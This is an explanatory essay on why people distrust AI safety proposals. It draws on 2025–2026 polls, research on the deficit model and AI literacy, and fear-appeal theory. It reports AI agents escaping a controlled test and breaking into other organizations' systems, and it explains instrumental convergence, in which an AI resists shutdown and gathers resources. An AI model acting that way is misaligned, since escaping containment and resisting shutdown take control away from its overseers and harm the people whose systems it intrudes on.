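# Public education, open discussion and distrust of AI safety proposals

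## What do people distrust about AI safety: the danger, the speakers or the remedies?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. People do this work in AI companies, universities, governments and campaign groups. An AI safety proposal is a rule, test, audit, slowdown or company practice meant to prevent such harm. Much of what they propose needs public consent because it costs money, delays products or gives somebody new powers.

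One example is independent testing, in which an outside body, called an independent evaluator, examines a model, perhaps by checking whether it can break into computers, and reports the results. Another is published safety rules, in which a company states in advance which dangerous abilities it will look for and what it will do if a model has them, such as holding back its release. A slowdown goes further, because developers would delay training more powerful systems so that testing and law have time to catch up.

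Many of these proposals respond to existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future. Pollsters mostly ask about extinction, which is easy to put into a question. Loss of control is harder to describe, since people might still be alive and even comfortable while machines made the important decisions and nobody could take them back. But not every safety proposal depends on existential risk. A testing rule, for example, can also catch a model that is good at fraud or hacking.

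Trust is the willingness to rely on someone, and trustworthiness is whether that person deserves it. Trust in AI, by contrast, is the willingness to rely on what an AI system produces. Distrust of AI can lead someone to welcome a proposal to restrain it. In September 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank on technology and national security, found that six in ten Americans distrusted AI somewhat or fully, while 97% agreed that AI safety and security should be subject to rules. Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group that campaigns for regulation, lists both results.

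### The warnings from 2023 to 2026

Warnings about existential risk from AI reached a wide audience in May 2023. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included hundreds of researchers, such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the heads of three leading AI developers, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The question of trust has been more complicated ever since, because some of the people giving the warning run companies that sell AI.

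The danger became easier to picture in July 2026, when AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI escaped a controlled test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Neither company knew at first, according to a Reuters report published in The Straits Times as *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*. Agents run by Anthropic and Meta also intruded on other organizations' systems, Hendrix (2026) noted in *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*. After the OpenAI incident, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier". Semafor reported that the signatories, who included Anthropic's chief executive and senior people at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, wanted technical and governance tools that would allow more time to deal with the risks.

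On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, publicly resigned. *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* (Sacchi and Buzzelli, 2026) summarizes Coxon's warning that AI systems acting increasingly on their own, and eventually improving themselves, could escape meaningful human control. Another Anthropic scientist, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. Within days, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on the industry to moderate its speed. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also took up the idea.

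President Donald Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and called the warnings a hoax. He and technology companies agreed to the White House Accord on September 29. The Egyptian outlet elbalad.news reported in *استطلاع* that the accord relies on voluntary measures, including outside evaluation of models and regular meetings on best practice, and adds no binding federal rules.

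Someone who remains unmoved by all this may doubt the danger, the speakers or the remedies. They may think the risk is imaginary, or much smaller than Hubinger's figure. They may accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the people who say so, perhaps because those people profit from AI or would gain power from regulating it. Or they may accept both the danger and the speakers' good faith but doubt the remedy, because they think a slowdown would fail or would hand the lead to China. Evidence about a model's behavior may help with doubts about the danger, but it will do little for someone who distrusts Altman or Congress.

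Fear of AI is different from distrust of AI safety, though frightened people may also trust nobody. The polls of autumn 2026 covered fear, belief in the risk, trust in the speakers and support for the remedies, but newspaper headlines often grouped them together as "concern about AI".

### The danger: few people dismiss it, and many worry more about something else

Only a minority of Americans dismiss the danger outright. For *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the Quinnipiac University Poll telephoned 1,202 adults between September 24 and 27 and asked, "How concerned are you that future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival?" Of those surveyed, 38% were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, 73% in total. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all.

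Other polls produced figures that look incompatible with this one. Public First, a London research firm, surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico from September 13 to 15. Blaze Media's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, so 63% saw at least a moderate risk. Ipsos surveyed 2,545 adults for ABC News and The Washington Post from October 9 to 13 and found that only 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction from the growth of AI, according to ABC's account in The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

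The figures range from a third of Americans to nearly three quarters because the polls use different scales and count different answers. ABC's 33% includes only people who chose the strongest answer, so it leaves out anyone who saw a smaller risk of extinction. Politico's 63% includes everyone who answered "moderate" or higher. Quinnipiac's 73% measures concern rather than estimated likelihood, and a person can reasonably be very concerned about a small chance of a terrible event. Quinnipiac also asked about future systems that "could potentially threaten" survival, which is a much weaker claim than that they would cause extinction.

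A woman who puts the chance of extinction at one in twenty might well tell ABC that the risk is not high, Politico that it is moderate, and Quinnipiac that she is very concerned. She would be left out of the 33% but included in the other two figures, even though her view was the same each time.

The polls nearly agree if we compare only the strong answers. Politico's "almost certainly" and "significant" add up to 37%, Quinnipiac's "very concerned" is 38%, and ABC's "high risk" is 33%. Together, the results suggest that somewhat more than a third of American adults take the extinction danger very seriously, roughly another third give it some weight, and about a quarter give it little or none. The comparison is rough because worry and probability are different quantities, though they are easy to confuse. For example, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser,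 2026) restates Quinnipiac's 73% as the share who believe there is a risk to human survival. That is a plausible inference from an answer about concern, but Quinnipiac did not ask whether people believed there was a risk.

How a poll recruits its respondents also matters. Roser compared five surveys that drew their respondents at random, including an earlier Quinnipiac poll and the ABC/Post/Ipsos poll, and left out polls from panels that anyone can join. Such panels can produce badly misleading results. Roser's example is an opt-in poll in which 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth; when the Pew Research Center put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% did. YouGov, which polls for CBS News and The Economist, uses volunteers and weights their answers so that the sample resembles the population. Politico's online poll is not among Roser's five, so it is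 reassuring that its results on extinction are close to those of the two random samples, but its other results deserve a little less weight where there is no random sample to compare them with.

People often doubt that extinction should take priority over other risks from AI. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of many lost jobs, 62% of people losing the ability to make decisions without AI, and 54% of growing inequality. Extinction ranked last of the five risks. Quinnipiac found a similar order when it asked which was more worrying, with 52% choosing humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% choosing autonomous AI agents harming it. This is awkward for safety advocates who start with rogue machines, because their listeners may already be more afraid of the people who own the machines.

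Ron Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, told the Associated Press that he worried mainly about a line of self-driving trucks running day and night on the interstate, though the film *Terminator* also came up. Fortune published the article as *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). In the AP-NORC poll behind it, the two worries ranked almost equally as tasks for government, with about eight in ten adults calling it extremely or very important to keep AI under human control and about as many saying the same of protecting workers.

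Party loyalty somewhat influences belief in the danger, and the direction of that influence may have changed during 2026. Fox News polled 1,004 registered voters between February 28 and March 2 and found that 52% were extremely or very concerned that AI would eventually take control of humans. Fox News' *Voters expect AI to transform our lives* shows that concern was highest on the right, at 63% among very conservative voters and 58% among Republicans generally. Trump later called the warnings a hoax, and in the ABC poll in October, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction. However, the two polls asked different questions, and Pew had already found in June that more Democrats (56%) than Republicans (49%) were more concerned than excited about AI, so Trump's remark cannot be the whole explanation.

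Repeated poll questions suggest that the warnings added little to general pessimism about AI, even though several of the September polls began within days of Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay, and 69% of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll had followed the news that AI companies wanted a slowdown. In March, 55% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives. In late September, after the break-in and the resignation, the figure was 53%. In the Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative effect on society went from 36% in August to 39% in September, a change within the three-point margin of error. Neither series measures belief that AI could cause extinction, which may have changed more.

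Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the American Abundance Institute, reads the Politico poll as an ordinary technology panic, with little harm so far but much fear about the future. Chilson points out that in every country but Spain at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and expects experience to calm them. The American trend does not obviously support this. Quinnipiac reported in *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) that Americans were using AI more while their views of it soured.

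Attitudes to AI outside the United States are more mixed than coverage of the September warnings suggested, and findings of a frightened public come mainly from rich Western countries. Politico's poll also covered Canada, Britain, France, Spain and Germany, with more than 2,000 respondents in each. In each of the six countries, between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and between 22% and 33% saw a very low risk or none, according to the Ukrainian article *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. After the warnings, YouGov reported growing concern in Britain in *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. A separate survey in nine countries found that people use AI, see its benefits and want it regulated, not banned, according to Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets*. Men were more positive about AI than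 women in all nine. Gallup asked about feelings toward AI in 37 countries, and positive feelings outnumbered negative ones in 34 of them, as Chalfant (2026) reported in *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*.

### The speakers: people doubt the executives more than the warning

Most Americans distrust the people who run AI companies. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 45% of Americans had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies and another 29% did not have much, for a total of 74%. Only 3% had a lot. Distrust also prevailed in August, when CNBC and Generation Lab asked 1,088 people whether they trusted nine prominent AI leaders to act responsibly, according to Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026). In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on September 20, 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

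In 2023 YouGov surveyed 1,001 Americans for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, and 82% did not trust AI companies to regulate themselves. In Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI*, Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research center critical of the industry, attributes the result to people's experience with social media, after a decade of watching technology companies promise to police themselves and fail. If she is right, people distrust the companies because of their record, and better explanations of AI would not change that.

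The Politico poll suggests that people who distrust AI executives don't necessarily dismiss the warnings that come from AI companies. Public First asked whether staff at AI laboratories truly believed their own fears that AI would kill everyone, or whether this was a way to market their products. Respondents in all six countries leaned toward thinking the warnings sincere, according to the Greek version of Politico's article, topontiki.gr's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026), and the Romanian one from Digi24. Neither version gives percentages, so the size of the suspicious minority is unclear. In the United States, people who voted for Trump in 2024 were more likely than Kamala Harris's voters to choose the marketing explanation. Some people in the industry also suspect marketing. Max Junestrand, who runs the AI company Legora, told Politico that much of the talk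 about the summer's hacking incidents was marketing that exaggerated what the models could do.

People can distrust the leaders of AI companies and still find the warnings sincere, partly because the poll questions were about different people. Quinnipiac asked about leaders, while Politico asked about laboratory staff, and a researcher who gives up a job has sacrificed something for the warning that a chief executive who stays has not. Sincerity is also only one part of trust. A person may believe that Amodei is honestly frightened and still refuse to rely on him to decide how fast Anthropic should go. Leaders who say they are building something that may kill people also give those people a reason to want someone else in charge.

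Americans also have little confidence in politicians, the obvious candidates to take charge. In the ABC poll, 26% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 19% trusted the Republicans more, and 49% trusted neither party. About two thirds disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, including half of the Republicans who do not identify with the MAGA movement. An AP-NORC poll two weeks earlier found almost the same level of disapproval, 67%.

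### The remedies: wide support for standards, less for an open-ended slowdown

Americans support AI safety proposals much more than they trust the people who make them. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it, and 91% considered guardrails for AI very or somewhat important. Gallup found similar support a year earlier, before any of the 2026 incidents. Eighty percent of its respondents, including 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans, wanted the government to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, and 72% said independent experts should test AI products.

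At least six in ten American adults both distrusted the leaders of AI companies and wanted independent standards for those companies. This minimum follows from a Quinnipiac poll that put both questions to one sample. In that poll, 74% had little or no trust in AI leaders, and 14% did not support independent standards. Even if everyone in the 14% also distrusted the leaders, 60% of the sample would still hold both views. Rounding and sampling error could move that figure by a few points, but it would remain a majority. Distrust of the speakers may well be one reason these people support the remedy.

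Support falls as the remedy becomes more costly or open-ended. In 2026, at least seven national polls asked Americans about the pace of AI, each with its own wording. Hendrix collected five of them, and the table adds the Reuters/Ipsos and Politico polls.

| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | What the pollster asked | Share on the side of slower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac | September 24–27 | 1,202 adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace, or move faster? | 77% (30% stop, 47% slow down) |
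| Economist/YouGov | October 2–5 | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | 71% |
| AP-NORC | September 24–28 | 2,140 adults | Is AI technology in the U.S. developing too fast, not fast enough, or about right? | 64% |
| Fox News | January 23–26 | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI moving too quickly, too slowly, or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| CBS News/YouGov | September 16–18 | 2,051 adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace, or speed up? | 55% (12% stop, 43% slow down) |
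| Reuters/Ipsos | Ended September 20 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| Politico/Public First | September 13–15 | 2,064 adults | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue it for the benefits? | 48% pause, 31% continue |

Three of these polls, by The Economist, AP-NORC and Fox, asked about the pace of AI, and a respondent who says it is moving too fast does not necessarily support any particular restriction. The other four asked what ought to happen. The most instructive comparison among them is between the Quinnipiac and CBS polls, which ran about a week apart and offered nearly the same four choices, yet 30% chose "stop" in the Quinnipiac poll and 12% in the CBS poll. The most likely reason is that Quinnipiac's respondents could stop or slow AI "until their safety can be evaluated", which gave the restraint a purpose and an end, while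 the CBS option to stop had neither. Quinnipiac also surveyed a random sample by telephone, while the CBS poll used a YouGov online panel, so the wording may not explain the whole gap, but it probably explains a substantial part of it.

A proposal to slow down until a named test is passed is probably easier to support than one simply to slow down.

China accounts for much of the remaining doubt. Most Americans in the CBS poll thought the country had to develop AI faster than China does, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* gives this as the reason they wanted to slow AI down rather than stop it. Of the polls that published party figures, this was the only one in which most Republicans did not take the slower side (41% did, against 68% of Democrats). Nearly half of Trump's voters told Politico that the United States must not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks.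 In Britain and Canada, by contrast, 53% would accept falling behind for the sake of safety.

Yet many Americans value both safety and competition with China. In the Quinnipiac poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the race and 69% called it important to compete with China, so at least half of respondents held both views. An opponent who says that a safety rule will help China raises a worry that many of the rule's supporters share.

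People also disagree about who should regulate AI. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach to AI and two in ten preferred rapid progress, but they had no common view about who should regulate it (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). In Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a study of 25 countries, more people trusted their own country and the European Union to regulate AI than trusted the United States or China, the two countries with the most advanced AI companies. This disagreement and distrust make a body independent of companies and political parties appealing. Sacchi and Buzzelli found majority support for an independent authority over generative AI in all 11 countries they surveyed, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to more than 80% in Britain. They collected their data in spring 2024, so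 the warnings of 2026 could not have affected the results.

Their survey also shows how much the demand for rules depends on who gains and loses from AI. Respondents considered different outcomes of using AI at work. They wanted strict regulation most when jobs disappeared and firms made no extra profit, and much less when new jobs appeared alongside the losses. This was true of respondents on both the left and the right. A safety proposal that deals only with extinction does not address this part of the public's concern.

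These polls leave out details that usually reduce support. "Independent safety standards" is an attractive phrase, and Quinnipiac's respondents did not have to say who would write the standards, who would pay, or what would happen to a company that failed them. People can also want a rule without expecting it to work, and trust in a remedy requires some of both. If OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed among themselves to a joint slowdown, it could look like collusion between competitors under American antitrust law, as the Russian newspaper Kommersant noted in *Politico* (2026).

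The White House Accord tests how far the public's support for remedies extends, because it relies on the voluntary cooperation of company leaders whom three quarters of Americans do not trust. In an Ipsos poll for ABC that began ten days after the signing, two thirds of respondents, including 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and 22% said it was doing about the right amount.

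## Does knowing more about AI make people trust safety proposals more?

Safety advocates often respond to distrust by explaining more. If a listener doubts that AI could escape human control, they describe how it might happen and expect the listener to then support testing or a slowdown. This expectation is a version of the deficit model, which holds that people distrust science or technology because they lack knowledge, and that teaching them will end the distrust. Social scientists have argued about this model for some forty years, mostly over nuclear power, genetically modified food and climate change.

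With AI, the model leads to two opposite expectations. In its original form, it implies that people who learn about a technology will come to like it, and people who like AI may see less need to restrain it. But safety advocates expect people who learn about AI to worry more and to support safety proposals. Much depends on what people learn, because a lesson on how a chatbot produces text is very different from one on how an independent evaluator tests the chatbot.

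### The deficit model and its critics

The usual starting point is *The Public Understanding of Science*, which the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, published in 1985. A working group under the geneticist Walter Bodmer argued that people who understood more science would make better decisions in their own lives and as citizens, and that scientists had a duty to explain their work. Social scientists later named this approach the "deficit model" as a criticism, because they thought its supporters blamed conflicts over science on public ignorance and ignored the conduct of scientists and officials.

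Brian Wynne, a sociologist at Lancaster University, studied sheep farmers in Cumbria, in northwest England, after rain carried fallout from the Chernobyl accident onto their hills in 1986. The government restricted the movement and slaughter of sheep and said the restrictions would last about three weeks, but on some farms they lasted for years. Government scientists had assumed that radioactive caesium would bind to the soil, as it does in lowland clay, but in the acid peat of the hills it kept passing into the grass. Officials made little use of what the farmers knew about their land and how their sheep grazed it. Many farmers also remembered the 1957 fire at the nearby Windscale nuclear plant and the secrecy that followed. Wynne concluded that the farmers were judging the scientists, reasonably, by how their institutions behaved, and that lessons on radiation would not have restored their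 trust. Sarah Myers West gives a similar explanation for American distrust of AI companies, which is that people remember what happened with social media.

In 2012 Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how people perceive risk, and his colleagues published a survey of about 1,500 American adults that measured science literacy, skill with numbers and concern about climate change. People who scored higher were slightly less worried on average, the opposite of what we would expect if ignorance caused indifference. The gap in concern between people with opposing cultural values was also widest among those who scored highest. Kahan argues that people want to agree with their own group, and that knowledge makes them better at finding reasons to do so. Americans are not yet nearly as divided over AI as over climate change, so teaching may still work better for AI. That could change if believing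 Trump's claim that warnings about AI are a hoax becomes a mark of party loyalty.

Neither critic showed that knowledge is irrelevant. The broadest evidence comes from *Science knowledge and attitudes across cultures* (Allum, Sturgis and colleagues, 2008), which reanalyzed raw data from 193 national surveys in 40 countries. Most of the surveys included a quiz of true-or-false statements, such as "antibiotics kill viruses as well as bacteria", and questions about whether science does more good than harm. For each survey, the researchers estimated how strongly knowledge correlated with favorable attitudes among people of the same age, gender and education. Otherwise, the result might only have shown that educated people both know more science and like it more.

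They found a small positive correlation between knowing scientific facts and thinking well of science in general, and it varied little between countries. Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis*, later found a positive correlation in all but one of 144 countries, using a 2018 survey. The deficit model is therefore partly right, since people who know more science tend to think slightly better of it almost everywhere. But a small correlation leaves most of the differences in people's attitudes unexplained, and it doesn't show that teaching someone facts will change their mind.

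The link is also less reliable for particular technologies, which is the relevant case for AI. Allum and colleagues review an earlier British study in which people with more textbook knowledge were more negative about research on human embryos, and another study, on agricultural biotechnology, that found well-informed people at both extremes. Knowledge seems to make opinions firmer and more consistent without determining whether they are favorable. Sturgis and Allum tested the deficit model and its rival together on survey data and concluded that knowledge clearly matters but interacts with other factors in complicated ways.

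### Well-informed people support AI regulation slightly more

The closest equivalent for AI safety is a survey by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. In December 2025 they asked 14,239 adults in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States how far they agreed that AI requires regulation. The average answer was 5.3 on a scale from 1 to 7. They measured knowledge with three multiple-choice questions, which asked respondents to identify a use of AI (face recognition), an AI company (Anthropic) and something people fear from AI (deepfakes). Fewer than a quarter got all three right.

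People who knew more about AI scored 0.26 points higher on support for regulation than everyone else. People who saw AI mainly as a risk scored 0.63 points higher than those who saw it mainly as an opportunity, a gap more than twice as large as the one for knowledge. Trust in technology firms was not significantly associated with support for regulation.

These figures come from a single statistical model that also accounts for country, age, education, income, political views and perceived risk. Because the model includes perceived risk, the 0.26-point difference is between people who were about equally worried, and greater fear alone does not explain why knowledgeable people were more supportive. They may have better understood what regulation could do, or had less faith that the industry would manage without it.

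The second part of the survey gives some support to the latter explanation. Lundgren and Tallberg showed each respondent nine pairs of imaginary proposals and asked which they preferred in each pair. The proposals varied at random in their aim (protecting people or promoting innovation), in who would develop them (governments or technology firms) and in whether they applied nationally or internationally. Aiming at safety made a proposal 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. Respondents with high and low knowledge favored safety to a similar degree, but those with high knowledge more strongly preferred proposals developed by governments to those developed by firms.

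This is the closest the survey comes to measuring trust in a proposal, but the comparisons by knowledge were exploratory, meaning that the researchers had not committed to a prediction beforehand. About four in ten respondents also failed a check on whether they were reading the questions. Careless respondents tend to do badly on a quiz and may also give lukewarm answers about regulation, which could account for part of the 0.26 points. Someone who recognizes Anthropic's name probably follows the news but may not know how an AI system could become dangerous.

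### Experts who know the safety arguments worry more

AI researchers are a useful comparison because they know how the technology works, but many have never studied the arguments about its risks. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 of them, mostly academics who had published at a leading machine-learning conference. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field asked how well they knew several ideas from AI safety and how much they agreed with statements such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly".

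One of the ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of an intelligent system to pursue certain intermediate goals whatever its final goal is. For example, a very capable AI system told to maximize a factory's output cannot do so if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. It also has a reason to acquire money and computing power, because they would help with almost any task. Many arguments that AI could escape human control depend on this idea, which also explains why a machine could resist people without hating them.

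Few of the experts were familiar with instrumental convergence. In the detailed results, 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name. By contrast, all of them had at least some knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Field writes in the abstract that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, which differs somewhat from the detailed results.

Experts who knew the safety ideas were more concerned. The better they knew instrumental convergence, the less they agreed that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI, although the correlation was modest (−0.23). The difference was larger for scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise systems more capable than themselves. Among experts who knew this idea at least fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field infers that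 skepticism about AI safety may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

Worry about AI may also lead people to learn about safety. Researchers who find the danger far-fetched have little reason to read about it, while some who are already worried may make a career of studying it. Safety researchers were 9% of the sample, and most came from the fellowship that supported the survey. They knew the terms and were far more worried than the rest, so they may account for much of the correlation. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed took part. Knowing the terms is also an imperfect measure of understanding. Half of the experts expected advanced AI to develop drives toward self-preservation and control, including many who did not know the name for the idea.

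Field also ran a small experiment that could have helped separate cause from effect. Each expert read one of four passages, assigned at random. Three warned of dangers from advanced technology, and one was an ordinary news article about preventing misuse of AI. The experts rated the same statements before and after reading. Their concern rose slightly, but by too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people completed the experiment, about 22 for each passage, so it could have missed a small or moderate effect. Some of the written comments recall Kahan's findings. One expert used technical knowledge to reject a warning, complaining that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph and arguing that by the same logic transistors would eventually shrink below the smallest length in physics.

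### Understanding AI can reduce its appeal

Research on AI literacy (knowledge of how AI works and how to use it) is mostly about trust in AI. A safety campaign that teaches people about AI may change their trust in the technology without changing their opinion of any safety proposal.

People who know less about AI tend to be keener on it, according to seven studies in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). In one of them, 234 American undergraduates took a 25-question test about AI and said how much of four writing assignments they would hand over to a chatbot. Students who got ten more questions right were, on average, about half a point less willing on a five-point scale. Most people expect the opposite. When the researchers asked four groups, between 64% and 74% of each said that people who understand AI would be keener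 on it.

Tully and colleagues suggest that this is because AI seems magical to people who do not know how it works. If a program can predict which jokes people will find funny, someone who knows little about AI may suppose that it has a sense of humor, and feel awe. Someone who knows that it matches patterns in data will be less impressed. The researchers measured this sense of magic and found that it accounted for part of the difference. Consistent with this explanation, the result reversed for tasks that do not seem to need human qualities, where people who knew more about AI were more willing to use it.

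In a study of 1,000 people, those who knew less about AI were more afraid of its impact on humanity and thought it less capable, but they were more interested in using it. Teaching such people how AI works might make them both less afraid and less eager to use it, so it is hard to predict how it would affect their support for a safety rule.

In contrast, *Artificial intelligence in nursing*, a review of studies of nurses and nursing students, includes a survey of 205 students in which higher AI literacy was associated with more positive attitudes to AI (correlations of 0.32 to 0.52). The results probably conflict because the students rated their own competence, whereas Tully and colleagues tested participants' knowledge. People who enjoy using AI may well feel competent at it without knowing much about how it works.

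Neither result comes from teaching people anything. Two experiments published in 2026 did give people new information, and both had clear effects on trust in AI or resistance to it, but neither measured trust in safety proposals.

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) studied 500 American adults' trust in chatbots for health information. One group saw only the familiar notice that AI can make mistakes. The other four read cards about specific risks, each with an example of a bad answer. Two of these four groups also read cards explaining why the errors arise, for instance because a chatbot generates text according to probability and often cannot trace its sources.

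The risk cards reduced trust in chatbots from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate drop of 0.45 standard deviations. Risks specific to health lowered trust more than general ones did. Explaining why the errors arise made little further difference, and the effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). This is discouraging for anyone who hopes that explaining the mechanism will persuade people when a list of dangers does not, though the study was about wrong medical answers rather than loss of control.

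Learning about the risks from the cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on a chatbot, unless they already understood AI fairly well. Many wrote that they should check important information, but few said how. Some participants tested the explanations against their own experience, much as Wynne's farmers had. One objected that chatbots do sometimes give their sources, and another suspected that the examples looked so poor because they did not come from the paid version.

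Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a much shorter lesson in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*. In their experiments, 3,208 Americans discussed a political question with a chatbot instructed to change their minds. Some first read a few sentences warning that people can prompt chatbots to persuade or manipulate, and that a chatbot may present only one side of an issue. Participants who didn't read the warning moved about 8 points toward the chatbot's side on a 100-point scale. The warning reduced this movement by 48% (plus or minus about 11 percentage points) and had no significant effect on participants' trust in AI in general.

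The two experiments may have had different results because participants learned different things. After Zhou and colleagues told participants about the machine's faults, they trusted chatbots less for health information in general. Participants whom Orchinik and Rand told about a motive became more careful in one conversation without turning against AI. The outcomes and subjects also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. But it fits the polls, in which Americans objected more to the people running AI companies than to the claim that AI is dangerous.

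### How a safeguard works and who gains from it

None of these researchers explained a safeguard to people and then measured whether they trusted it more. Yet knowing how the safeguard works probably matters most for trust in a proposal. Someone deciding whether to rely on independent testing needs to know what the evaluator does with the model, who pays for the work, whether the company can suppress the results, and what happens if the model fails. A person can understand instrumental convergence and how chatbots work without knowing any of these things.

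Knowing who gains from a safety proposal could also affect whether people trust it. The closest test of this is Orchinik and Rand's warning about a chatbot's instructions, which suggests that a few sentences about motive can halve a chatbot's influence. A reminder that an AI company would profit from a safety rule might similarly weaken the company's case for it. If so, advocates with a financial interest would do better to disclose it themselves than to let an opponent raise it.

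Researchers could easily test this directly by randomly assigning people to four groups. One group would learn how AI works, another how people could lose control of it, and a third how a particular safeguard works and who benefits from it, while the fourth would be taught nothing. Researchers would then use separate questions to measure everyone's fear of AI, belief in the risk, trust in the advocates, and trust in the safeguard. There is some evidence on how the first two lessons might affect fear and belief, but very little on trust in the safeguard.

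The third lesson could also reduce trust, and sometimes it should. For example, someone reassured by the outside evaluation in the White House Accord has good reason to rely on it less after learning that the evaluation is voluntary.

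## What does a frightening message about AI do to the people who hear it?

People who warn about AI often want to frighten their listeners as well as inform them. Psychologists use the term "fear appeal" for a message that describes a threat in order to change people's attitudes or behavior. Most research on fear appeals concerns health, where a doctor might describe lung cancer to persuade smokers to quit. The 2023 statement on extinction resembles a fear appeal, but its signatories named nothing an ordinary reader could do.

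Some critics of extinction warnings think the warnings are too frightening or too strange for people to take in. Others think people take them in so readily that they lose interest in the harm AI already does. Researchers have tested both ideas, but only some of that research is about AI.

### Why the same warning can lead to action or denial

The communication researcher Kim Witte (1992) tried to explain in *Putting the Fear Back into Fear Appeals* why some frightening messages succeed and others fail. Witte called the theory the extended parallel process model because frightened people can respond in two parallel ways, by dealing with the danger or with their own fear.

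Listeners first judge how severe a threat is and how likely it is to harm them. If it seems trivial or remote, they do nothing, however good the remedy. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, gives the example of radon, a radioactive gas that collects in houses and can cause lung cancer. In 1988 American officials urged 80 million households to test for it. The tests were simple and cheap, but the public hardly responded, because people assumed their own homes were safe.

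If the threat seems serious, the listener becomes afraid and then judges efficacy, meaning whether the remedy works and whether they can carry it out. Someone who fears skin cancer and trusts sunscreen will control the danger by wearing it. But if they think it is too late for sunscreen, they will control the fear instead, and may refuse to think about cancer, deny the risk, or decide that the message is an attempt to manipulate them. According to Witte, the threat determines how strongly people respond, and efficacy determines whether they control the danger or the fear.

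Suppose a scientist tells an audience that AI could escape human control within ten years and kill everyone, but doesn't suggest any remedy. Some listeners find this far-fetched and are unmoved. According to Witte, those who believe it fall back on what they already think because they haven't been offered a remedy. A frightened listener who already distrusts AI companies and politicians may stop reading about AI, insist that people can always switch a machine off, or conclude that the scientist is advertising a product.

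Suppose instead that the scientist also explains how independent evaluators can test a model before its release, describes a case in which testers caught a dangerous ability in time, and names a bill that would require such tests. The threat is the same, but listeners now know of a remedy that might work and can call their legislator about it. Witte would expect more people in this audience to act.

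Stating a remedy is not always enough. Witte describes a critical point where people's sense of threat overtakes their confidence in the remedy, and they stop trying to control the danger and try to control their fear instead. An audience might accept testing as a good answer to AI models that help hackers, but think it hopeless against a machine far cleverer than its testers. A speaker who makes the machine sound more and more powerful while still offering only testing could push listeners past that point.

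The theory fits public dangers less well than private ones. A person can take their own precautions against sunburn, but protection from a runaway AI requires laws and the cooperation of many other people. Witte also classes angry protests by people living beside a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, but an AI campaigner might think protesting is the most useful thing a frightened person could do.

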